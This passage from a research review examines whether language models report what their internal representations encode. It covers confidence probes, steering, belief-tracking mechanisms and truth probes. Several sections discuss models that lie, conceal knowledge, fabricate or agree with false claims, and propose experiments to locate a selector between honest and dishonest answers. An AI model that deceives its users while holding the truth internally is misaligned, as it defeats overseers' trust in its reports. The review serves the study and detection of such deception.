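A deeper problem is that separate copies, as defined here, carry the same quantity, whereas accuracy and stated confidence are different quantities. In the line-breaking case, both states are counts of the same characters. Miao and Ungar's probes predict two numbers that often disagree, and good predictors of different numbers will usually have different weights.

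Suppose the activations are

$$h = (m, s)$$

where $m$ is the model's estimate of its chance of being right and $s$ is some unrelated tendency to sound sure. If stated confidence is $0.04m + s$, the best probe for it has weights $(0.04, 1)$, while the best probe for $m$ has weights $(1, 0)$. The cosine between them is 0.04. Yet the network has only one estimate of its accuracy, and the report hardly draws on it. Calling this a second copy of the estimate would be a mistake, because $s$ was never an estimate of accuracy.

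It is also unclear whether the accuracy probe reads an estimate that the model has made. The probe is applied before the model answers, when the problem's topic, length and required operations can already indicate how hard it is. The probe could combine this information to predict accuracy even if the network never combines it into an estimate of its own. To show that the model knows its chance of success in the operational sense, researchers would have to change the activations along the accuracy direction and find that the model's behaviour changes, for example in whether it skips the problem.

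Miao and Ungar show that the direction for stated confidence has a causal effect on the model's ratings. They added it to the activations at different strengths while the model rated its confidence. On maths problems, Qwen's average rating was 66.0% without steering, 29.3% with a strength of −0.75 and 92.5% with +0.75. A direction found on maths problems also changed the ratings on general knowledge questions. They did not test whether steering along the accuracy direction changes the ratings, which would test more directly whether the model uses that information when it reports its confidence.

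Another limitation of the steering direction is that it may partly represent instructions about which numbers to give. To get high and low ratings for the same question, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the prompt, most of which included instructions on how the model should rate itself. One version instructed it to assume that it was likely to be wrong and to give ratings below 20 for most problems. Comparing ratings of the same question also removes differences in difficulty. This is sensible for building a control, but difficulty is the main thing that should make an honest rating vary.

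### Correcting the report by steering

Miao and Ungar found a way to reduce the gap. They use the accuracy probe to estimate the chance that the model will solve a problem, then steer the model to state roughly that number. To choose the steering strength, they tried strengths from −2 to +2 on a separate set of questions and recorded the model's average rating at each one. For each problem, they use the strength whose average rating matches the probe's estimate.

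For example, Qwen's average rating on maths problems was 35.7% at a steering strength of −0.50 and 48.6% at −0.25. If the probe estimates a 40% chance of success, a strength of about −0.4 should therefore produce an average rating close to 40%. The strength changes with the probe's estimate for each problem. The model solves the problems in a separate run without steering, because changing its ratings while it solved them had reduced its accuracy.

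They measured the result by expected calibration error. This groups questions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group $b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of questions in the group and $N$ is the total. If a model assigns 90% confidence to its answers on a hundred questions and gets 60 right, that group has a gap of 30 percentage points.

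| Model | Error before steering (percentage points) | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

These improvements are large, but they are weak evidence about whether the model has separate copies. The researchers read one signal with a probe and then pushed the output towards it. The same procedure would work with any good estimate of a problem's difficulty, including one from a different model. The result shows that the activations contain enough information to correct the ratings, but it doesn't show where the uncorrected ratings come from.

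### How a model produces its rating

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways a model might produce the confidence it reports. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and its answer. Or it might evaluate the answer automatically as it finishes writing it, store the result, and retrieve it if later asked how confident it is.

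In most of the experiments, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, received a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a newline and instructions for rating its confidence. The most important position is the newline just after the answer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the newline cannot depend on the later request for a rating. If changing those activations changes the rating, the model must already have stored something relevant to its confidence.

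Steering at the newline raised or lowered the stated confidence, with the largest effect in layers 21–25. Steering at the colon just before the rating had its largest effect later, in layers 30–35. Steering at the token immediately after the newline had no such effect, so disturbing just any nearby token was not enough to change the stated confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues then moved whole activations between trials. When a trial with high confidence received the newline activation from one with low confidence, the confidence rating fell, and the reverse exchange raised it. They also exchanged activations between trials with similar confidence, to control for the disturbance caused by importing an activation from another question. The effect relative to this control peaked at layer 26. The newline activation therefore carries information about confidence that transfers to other questions,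 not only the content of the answer.

To trace how the information travels, they blocked attention between particular positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9:

| Attention blocked | Share of ratings that changed |
|---|---|
| From the final colon to the question and answer | About 10%, the same as a control |
| From the final colon to the newline | Up to about 21%, in layers 30–36 |
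| From the newline to the answer | About 20%, in layers 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that the model stores information from the answer at the newline and later retrieves it at the colon. This can't be the only route, since blocking either link left most ratings unchanged. With the original, longer prompt, blocking the direct link from the colon to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe stored confidence as the main mechanism and allow for others.

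These findings count against one version of the separate-copies view, in which the model constructs its confidence from scratch when asked, because the model has made some evaluation of the answer before then. But the state that produces the answer seems to differ from the state behind the rating. Steering, patching or blanking the activations at the last token before the answer, which directly determine the answer's first word, had no effect on stated confidence. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 38% for the newline activations.

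The separation may depend on the format of the question. A model can evaluate multiple-choice options before choosing one, but with an open-ended question it has no complete answer to evaluate until it has written one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions. Just before it answered, its activations explained 39% of the variance in its stated confidence and 58% of the variance in a confidence measure based on the probabilities of the options. Before it had seen the options, they explained almost none of either. The paper describes both measures as imperfect readouts of one richer representation, but these probing results cannot show that both depend on one state.

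### What a stated confidence tracks

Even if a model stores an internal state and later retrieves it, that state may not estimate the model's chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, by Kumaran, compares stated confidence with a later decision whether to stand behind the answer. A model first answers a question and rates its confidence, with no mention of the later decision. In a separate step, it sees its answer again and either commits to showing it to an imaginary user or abstains by saying "I don't know".

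Kumaran measured how well the rating predicts each outcome, using the difference

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term measures how well the rating separates answers the model commits to from those it abstains from, and the second measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, covering eight models, the average difference was +0.16. For confidence based on the probabilities of the answer options, it was close to zero.

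A rating can predict a model's decision to abstain better than it predicts correctness and still be the model's sincere estimate of correctness. Suppose a model poorly estimates whether it is right, reports that estimate as its rating, and abstains whenever the estimate is below 50%. The rating will predict the decision perfectly but correctness badly.

Kumaran tried to rule this out by removing the part of the rating that the option probabilities could predict. In the eight combinations for models that do not write out their reasoning, what remained still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. This shows that the rating and the decision share something besides accurate information about the answer, but it need not be a separate signal for commitment. If the model bases both on the same faulty estimate, errors in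 the estimate will affect both. Removing the accurate part would then leave errors that predict the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

The activations show the same pattern. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at the position just after the answer predicted the model's later decision to commit or abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen the instructions about that decision. A second probe at the same position predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66, and the cosine similarity between the two probes was −0.01. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the information about the decision appeared once the model had answered.

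The score of 0.66 for correctness is also relevant to Miao and Ungar's claim that models contain more information about their accuracy than they report. Combining the model's two kinds of stated rating with its option probabilities gave about the same score, so in this test the activations contained little linearly readable information about correctness beyond what these outputs revealed. Miao and Ungar may have found more because they mostly used maths problems, whose difficulty is easier to judge from the question than the difficulty of an obscure fact.

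The method again affects how separate the directions appear. When Kumaran used differences in means to find directions for stated confidence and option probabilities, the cosine between them was 0.35–0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4 and about 0.80 in Gemma 3. These values are much higher than the near-zero ones from the probes, but they compare stated confidence with the model's evidence for its answer, not with whether the answer was correct. From Gemma 3 alone, one would probably conclude that the two kinds of confidence largely share a representation.

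Kumaran also tested whether the direction for stated confidence affects behaviour. He removed the part of the Gemma 4 direction that it shared with option probabilities, then added the remainder just before the model either committed to an answer or abstained. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained without steering. So a direction associated with stated confidence can also affect whether the model commits to its answer. This is closer to evidence for sharing than for separate copies, although the same direction could still control two separate states that have the same format.

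### Whether the findings on confidence are compatible

All three sets of results can be true, partly because they concern different reports. Miao and Ungar asked models to predict their success without solving the problem, so there was no answer to evaluate and the storage mechanism that Kumaran and colleagues found at the newline could not have operated. A model may judge a question by how familiar or difficult it looks, but judge a finished answer differently. The two judgements could use different representations even if each report accurately reflected the representation behind it.

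For ratings given after an answer, the evidence suggests that the model evaluates its answer as soon as it has written it. The resulting state is only loosely related to correctness, but it helps determine both the stated confidence and whether the model later keeps its answer. A probe trained to detect correctness can therefore find a different direction from one trained to predict the rating or the decision to keep the answer, even if the network has not made two copies of the same estimate.

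The interpretations are harder to combine than the results. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in an answer that a probe gives a 40% chance of being right. On Miao and Ungar's account, the model has the lower estimate and fails to report it. On the account that fits Kumaran's results better, the model may be accurately reporting an overconfident state that will guide its behaviour. Steering along the probe's accuracy direction just after the answer could help distinguish these accounts. If steering changed whether the model committed to the answer but didn't change its stated confidence, that would be good evidence that the model uses one estimate and reports another. If both changed together, the stated confidence would be a report of something the model uses, even if it predicted accuracy poorly.

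## The view that the store is shared and the selection is separate

A model can give two different answers about one object without having two systems for storing information about it. In the earlier example, a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues consider two explanations. The model might label each colour as it stores it, marking blue as Anna's belief and red as reality. Or it might store both colours in the same unlabelled format and select one only when it reaches the question. They argue for the second explanation, and call the unlabelled store a value slot and the selector a router.

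The text has two colours at two positions. The shared slot is a set of directions that can represent a colour at either position, rather than one state that holds both. If a similar selector determined whether a model stated what it knows, the model could give a false report without storing a second copy of the fact.

### Searching for the slot

Steele and colleagues find the slot with distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). They run the model on "Anna believes the cup is blue" and on the same sentence with "red". Then they copy a small part of the activation at one layer and position from the red run into the blue run. If the output is now that Anna thinks the cup is red, the copied part controls the colour.

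The search begins with an arbitrary set of directions. It measures how probable the swap makes the answer "red", adjusts the directions slightly to make that answer more probable, and repeats this over many pairs of texts. The model's own weights stay fixed. If the columns of $R$ are the directions, at unit length and perpendicular to one another, the swap is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{blue}} + R R^\top (h_{\text{red}} - h_{\text{blue}})$$

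With a single direction, this is the patching formula given earlier. A flexible search can find directions that the network doesn't normally use, so it is more informative to test the same directions on a task that wasn't used in the search.

One such task leaves the belief unstated: "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol thinks the cup is". The model has to infer "blue" from what Carol saw. Steele and colleagues trained the two subspaces mentioned earlier, one on stated beliefs and the other on inferred beliefs. In models without instruction training, each subspace controlled the other's form of belief at 74–97%. The two share only about three dimensions, so those dimensions probably account for most of this control. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, the stated-belief subspace controlled inferred beliefs at only 47%, while the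 inferred-belief subspace controlled stated beliefs at 89%.

The model still arrives at inferred and stated beliefs differently. Changing which painter Carol saw altered the inferred belief in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but adding a sentence about who saw what never altered a stated belief.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, had already studied how models retrieve beliefs from stories like these. In one of their stories, the first character fills a container with beer and the second fills another with coffee. When asked a question, the model first forms a pointer, roughly "the second drink", and later follows it to retrieve "coffee". To separate these steps, they patched the last token of the prompt in Llama-3-70B with the activation from another story, where the characters appeared in the opposite order and the correct answer was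 "tea". Patching after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea". Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was not the right answer in either story. At those layers, the copied activation must therefore have carried a position in the story rather than a drink. This is clear evidence that a model can represent which value to read separately from the value itself.

### One slot for belief and reality

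Steele and colleagues found that a subspace trained on Anna's belief had nearly full control over answers about the cup's real colour. It should have had little control if the slot labelled its contents. They summarise the transfer between belief and reality as 89–95%, although the averages were 95% for Qwen2.5-14B, 89% for Mistral-7B and 87% for OLMo-2-7B. Transfer was 94% when they replaced colours with materials.

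The paper describes this swap as happening at the value's token in one place and at the token where the model answers in another. If it happened at the answering token, the result could be trivial, since replacing a colour the model has already retrieved would change the answer to any question. But the transfer in Qwen2.5-7B held at five layers, ranging from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through the network. In Llama-3-70B, the drink reached the last token only about 70% of the way through. If Qwen retrieves answers at a similar depth, the trivial explanation cannot account for the transfer at the earlier layers.

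Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it distinguished colours in the clause about belief from colours in the clause about reality with perfect accuracy. The label is present at the colour's position, but outside the directions that control the answer, so the probe alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion about labels.

### Two selectors

To find the selector, Steele and colleagues intervened on the last token of a question about a cup that is red but that Anna believes is blue. The model would normally answer this question with the real colour. They copied in part of an activation from a text about another object in a third colour, such as "Anna believes the bowl is green". The model should then answer "green" if the copied part carried a colour, and "blue" if it carried only the choice of belief over reality. It answered with the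 cup's believed colour every time. The reverse swap also worked every time, and both results held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo-2.

Belief and reality had separate selectors, rather than sharing one selector with two settings. Substituting one selector for the other produced at most 28% of the normal effect. Even the best-aligned directions of their subspaces had a cosine of only 0.19–0.28.

The model also relies on these selectors in ordinary runs, without patching. In OLMo-2, removing the belief selector reduced correct answers about belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality selector reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2%. Removing the wrong selector or a random subspace had almost no effect. One control failed in Qwen. Copying a belief selector into a question that was already about belief should change nothing, but it sometimes disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues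 attribute this to slightly unnatural activations in the donor texts.

### Fiction, memory and hypotheticals

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, looked for the same arrangement in other contexts where an object can differ from how it is in reality. A cup might be blue in reality but green in a painting, in a film, yesterday, or "if things were different". They trained a selector on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the selector's effect in its own context, the average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Selectors trained on paintings transferred least well.

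This sharing is compatible with separate selectors for belief and reality, because it is among contexts that depart from reality. But selectors can separate within that group too. When a text said what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, the two beliefs used the same slot, with a transfer of at least 90%, while their selectors had no effect on each other. The search was trained to tell past from present belief, so it would have missed anything the two selectors had in common. The selector an experiment finds therefore depends partly on the alternatives it contrasts.

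### Changing an inference without changing the report

In the companion paper, the experiment closest to knowing and reporting gives the model a coloured object and a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. The model either states the colour or says who gets the object. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to control the stated colour and another to control the recipient, then measured how often each subspace changed each answer.

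| Model and subspace | Stated colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on the recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on the colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B, trained on the recipient | 29% | 100% |

An intervention could thus change what the model inferred while usually leaving its report unchanged. In Qwen, an intervention could also change the report without affecting the inference at all. Steele and colleagues conclude that the value a model states and the value it reasons with are causally separable. On their account, both answers depend on the same stored colour, but the model reads it through different features for each.

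A simpler explanation of the results is that the intervention in Qwen may come too late. The paper's standard place to intervene is layer 34 of 36, which leaves very little computation for applying a rule. If the model has already worked out the recipient by then, changing the colour would not affect it. The subspace trained on the recipient might then carry the conclusion, "Anna" or "Ben", rather than a second version of the colour. In Falcon3 the standard layer is 13 of 22, and changing the colour there did change the recipient about half the time, as this explanation would predict.

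Adding a second rule that sorts the same colours differently would help distinguish a subspace that carries a colour from one that carries "Anna", because only the first should redirect both rules correctly. Repeating the experiment at earlier layers would also help. The published result comes from one rule and one training run per model.

*CARD* (2026) reports a similar separation in four models that process images and text. Steering along a direction for a character's belief improved answers about what the character believed or knew by 2.7 to 10.6 percentage points, but had essentially no effect on predictions of the character's actions. The paper calls this a routing failure. However, before steering, all four models had the same accuracy on the action questions, about 66%, which the paper takes as a sign that they were giving a fixed default answer. They may not have been using any representation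 of the belief to predict actions.

### From a character's belief to the model's own

None of the cup experiments involves a false report. When the model says that Anna thinks the cup is blue, it is correctly describing a character. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) argues that an objective does not become the model's own just because a prompt gives it to a character, and the same applies to beliefs.

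The task also differs from lying because the text supplies both colours and the wording of the question determines which is correct. A model that lies may have to invent its false answer, and may do so in response to the same question it would otherwise answer honestly. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from three templates with a small set of colours, names and objects. But a selector trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on one verb.

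A case nearer to honesty is one where the model's own knowledge is one of the two alternatives. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, gave Llama-3.1-8B statements such as "The capital of France is London" and finetuned it to answer either from the statement or from what it had learned in training, as instructed. They then used a version of distributed alignment search to find a single direction $u$ that controls the choice at layer 16:

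$$h_{\text{patched}} = h - (u \cdot h)\,u + c\,u$$

This removes the activation's own value along $u$ and replaces it with $c$. The model then tends to answer "London" when $c$ is 6 and "Paris" when $c$ is −6. With no instruction in the prompt, these settings produced both correct answers for 83% of the statement-question pairs, compared with 95% when the model had written instructions. The same direction reached 73% in the model without this finetuning, so the finetuning probably did not create the direction. The model seems to retrieve the actual answer later, around layer 24.

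This is good evidence for a selector between what a model knows and a false statement in the text it is given. But a model that answers "London" when told to follow the text isn't lying, and the false answer again comes from the text.

Studies of actual falsehoods have found components that could belong to a selector. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie when answering questions it normally gets right. Turning off 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced false answers to roughly its ordinary error rate. At the formatting tokens just before its reply, the model combines the subject of the question with the instruction to lie, so turning off these heads may only have prevented the instruction from taking effect.

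In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) silenced a small set of heads in Gemma-2-2B. The model then agreed with users' false claims 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed (69% before and 70% after). Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge. But the heads also carry a signal that a statement is wrong, so silencing them may have removed the model's grounds for disagreeing, rather than changed how it selects what to report. In that case, the unchanged accuracy would suggest that the model can judge statements by another route, which is closer to the view that knowing and reporting use separate copies of the information.

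### A hypothesis about honest and dishonest answers

Under this hypothesis, a model keeps one representation of a fact, and a separate selector determines whether the model states that fact or something else. None of these experiments tests the hypothesis directly.

Such a selector would have to be independent of content. Copying it from an honest answer about one fact into a dishonest answer about another should make the second answer honest. It would also have to leave the stored fact unchanged, so that other behaviour that depends on the fact stays the same.

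The game Jayabahu (2026) designed in *The Truth Was Never Gone* would be a good starting point. The prompt states that an access flag is 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B that answered falsely on every rival trial tested, and showed that probes could still read the true value from its activations. The next step would be to use distributed alignment search on the last token of the question, swapping in activations from honest trials.

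Suppose the flag is 1 and a rival asks, so the model answers 0. Changing the stored flag and changing the selector would both turn this into a 1, so one donor trial is not enough to tell them apart. Two donors are:

| What the swap carries | Donor: ally asks, flag is 0 | Donor: ally asks, flag is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The selector for honest answers | 1 | 1 |
| The donor's stored flag | 1 | 0 |
| The donor's answer | 0 | 1 |

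Only a selector makes the model answer 1 with both donors. Even that result could come from a representation of who is asking, which would affect honesty only in this game. To rule that out, the same subspace would have to work on lies with another cause. The prompt also states the flag outright. When the models had to infer it, none of those Jayabahu tested deceived reliably.

The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to deny knowing the user's gender would allow a stronger test, because they still use that gender when they translate into French. Switching the selector to honest should make such a model report that the user is a woman, without changing the feminine endings in its translations. Researchers could then leave the selector on honest and change the stored gender. If both the endings and the report changed, that would support a shared store, but if only the endings changed,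 the report would probably depend on a separate copy. The test would have to run without written reasoning, because these models describe their hidden behaviour in that reasoning and could copy the answer from it.

A selector found in models that were told or trained to lie might not operate when a model deceives without instruction. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared directions for spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At the last token of the prompt, where a selector might be expected to act, the cosines between them were only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Yet when Luikham steered against the instructed direction from that token, 97% of the responses that had contained spontaneous fabrications became honest, compared with 35% for random directions. The two kinds of deception may therefore share some mechanism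 despite the low cosines. However, there were few fabrications, and the 35% for random directions suggests that many of them were easy to disrupt.

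## The view that a gap between probe and output does not show two representations

A probe sometimes finds the right answer in a model's activations when the model gives the wrong one. Sceptics think this is not enough to conclude that the network stores the truth in one place and answers from another. A probe can be more accurate than the model's answers for mundane reasons, it may detect something other than a belief, and it may read information that the model never uses. Any of these could produce the gap without a second representation, though none of them shows that the network has only one.

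### Why a probe can score higher than the model

Asked whether Sting is a police officer, a language model may give a high probability to "yes" while a probe on its activations prefers "no". (Sting is a musician who sang with a band called the Police.) Some researchers had compared such cases to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at how confident each side was in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and sorted the disagreements into three classes:

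- Confabulation: the probe is unsure, and the model is confidently wrong.
- Deception: the probe is confidently right, and the model is confidently wrong.
- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions, and the model's answers do better on others.

Only deception looks like hidden knowledge, and Liu and colleagues use the word "deception" without implying intent. It was rare on two of their three question sets. It was more common on the third, CREAK, but the probe also made more errors there, and the models' own answers were close to chance. Liu and colleagues suspect a better prompt would have changed the CREAK results substantially.

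For GPT-J, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Question set | Model's answers | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no search queries) | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

On SciQ, averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's gave better results than using the probe alone. The model's answers therefore contained information that the probe missed. This would be odd if the probe read the truth and the answers were a corrupted version of it.

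The probe also had an unfair advantage because it learned from labelled examples and the model did not. When Liu and colleagues finetuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ.

They attribute much of the probe's remaining advantage to better calibration, meaning that its probabilities more closely match how often it is right. An invented example shows how this can look like hidden knowledge. Suppose a network computes a single score from 0 to 10 for how likely a statement is to be true, and the model's answer and the probe's both depend only on that score. The model tends to agree with whatever it reads, so it answers "true" whenever the score is above 3. The probe has learned from labelled statements to answer "true" only above 6.5.

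| Statements | Scores | Model right | Probe right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five true ones | 9, 8, 7, 7, 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Five false ones | 6, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Accuracy | | 70% | 90% |

The model and the probe apply different thresholds to the same score. As a result, the model calls three false statements true while the probe correctly calls them false, which makes the model seem to know more than it says. The score ranks the true statement above the false one in 24 of the 25 possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.96 regardless of the threshold.

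Comparing AUROCs instead of accuracies removes this problem. The measure of hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues use also removes it, because it compares two answers to the same question and a general bias towards "true" affects both. Burns and colleagues corrected the models' answers for such a bias, and their probe still did four points better, so a misplaced threshold is unlikely to explain every gap.

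In some comparisons, the probe has no advantage over the output to explain. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of 500 trivia questions a model would get wrong. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model gave to its own answer predicted errors better than a probe did. On Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC was 0.761 for the answer probability and 0.660 for the probe.

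### Whether the probe reads a belief

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that even if a probe contains more information than the output, that information may not be the model's belief about what is true. People can only label statements whose truth is settled. Among those, truth almost always coincides with being commonly believed, easy to verify online or accepted by scientists, so a probe could learn any of these properties instead. This is a simpler form of the human simulator problem from the vault argument.

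They trained probes on LLaMA 30b with statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes did worse than chance. One would expect this of a probe that responded to familiar pairings, such as the earth and the sun, and ignored the word "not". Probes still did poorly when their training also included the positive version of every test statement and 550 labelled negations on another subject.

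The probes read only three layers near the end of the network, and a reader of the post objected that middle layers usually work better. So the result is stronger evidence against those probes than against truth probes in general. Training a probe for consistency, as contrast-consistent search does, doesn't solve the problem either, because a probe that tracks common belief could be just as consistent.

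The probability a probe outputs may also differ from the model's own confidence. Training penalises the probe for inaccurate probabilities, so the probe learns to output 0.8 when 80% of statements with similar activations are true. The model could be much more or less confident than that, or have no level of confidence.

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for calling a representation belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

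| Condition | What it requires | How truth probes do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is right about facts the model should have learned | Usually well, on statements like those in training |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together across negations, rephrasings and combinations of sentences | Badly in the tests on LLaMA 30b |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works for different subjects | Unevenly, as when probes trained on ordinary facts failed on answers changed to please the user |
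| Use | The output depends on the state as it would on a belief | Nobody has a comprehensive test |

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Their reason for requiring uniformity is more practical. A network could track truth differently for each subject, and they accept that it would then have beliefs in some sense, but people would struggle to read them.

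Use is the most important condition for comparing knowing with reporting. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark reversed a supposed truth signal and checked whether the model became worse at labelling statements "True" or "False". A decline would show that the model's reports depend on the signal, but not whether anything else does.

Their own imagined example comes closer to what is needed. Someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model recommends the newspaper. The advice depends on the belief without stating it. If the same intervention also made the model deny that umbrellas keep people dry, that would be evidence for a shared representation. Such tests are hard to design because the effect of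 a belief depends on what the system is trying to do. An accurate belief is useful to a model whether it aims to deceive or to inform.

### Recalling a fact and getting it right

Probes may detect something closer to recall than to truth. A model trained on many texts that mention Barack Obama near the word "Chicago" might give Chicago as his birthplace, although he was born in Honolulu. That error comes from something the model has learned about Obama. A made-up birthplace for a person the model has learned nothing about does not draw on any such memory.

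In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations distinguish both kinds of error from correct answers. They gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 prompts of this type. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as based on a learned association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. This gave 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others.

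Probes separated correct answers from errors not based on an association with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but from association-based errors with AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.69. After being trained to refuse using examples of each kind, the model refused 82% of new questions that would have led to errors not based on an association, but only 33% of those that would have led to association-based errors. Association-based errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular, so the probes are weakest on the subjects people probably ask about most.

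The sorting method partly explains the overlap, because it selects errors in which attention to the name matters as much as it does for correct answers. But a probe on the last token, which doesn't read attention directly, also reached only 0.69.

These results are compatible with models having beliefs. If a model has learned the wrong birthplace and sincerely reports it, a probe that reads its beliefs should not flag the answer. But the results are a problem for inferring hidden knowledge from a successful probe. When a probe flags an invented birthplace, it has probably detected that the model has nothing to recall, in which case the network holds no correct birthplace that differs from the answer. When the model recalls the wrong city, its answer matches what it has learned, so neither case involves two versions of the fact.

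Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out a related mistake in most truth probes, which have only two possible outputs. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never learned anything about Bissau has no grounds for treating it as true or false. They therefore trained a probe with a third output, "neither", using sentences about invented places such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

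Across 16 open models, ordinary two-way probes often classed the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. The probe with three outputs did better, including on subjects absent from its training data. Its directions for "true" and "false" were also far from opposite, so a low score for truth is not the same as a high score for falsehood. If a model outputs that Bissau is in Congo and a two-way probe returns "false", the probe may have detected only that the claim is unfamiliar to the model. One weakness is that names like "Staakess" look unusual, so the third output may partly detect strange words.

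### Information that is readable but may not be used

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows a large gap between probe and behaviour. The SelfAware dataset contains ordinary trivia questions and unanswerable ones, such as those asking for predictions or opinions. A linear probe at layer 15 separates the two kinds with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, the average of its accuracy on each. Yet the model abstains on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

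The model also abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%), so its decisions to abstain did not follow answerability at all. This counts against the interpretation that it knows it cannot answer and answers anyway. The unanswerable questions it answered were on average slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end of the probed direction than those it declined. The probe may only detect that a question is hypothetical or philosophical, and answering such a question is often reasonable. A small language model decided which replies counted as abstentions, and the manual check covered only 15 of them. Without an intervention, these figures do not show that the probed state affects anything.

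In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) probed and steered Gemma 2-2B on questions about invented names, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated these questions from ones about real things, but the model made up an answer about 70% of the time. Steering along the difference in means between the two groups made it refuse *less* often. A second direction, built from the output weights of words that begin cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately", also detected the invented names, and steering along it reduced made-up answers to about 40%. The two directions had cosines of −0.06 and 0.12 with a direction for refusing.

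Steering worked much better on the format of the output. Adding one direction completely stopped the model from wrapping its data in code markers, which it had done every time before. The same direction also detected which format the model was about to use.

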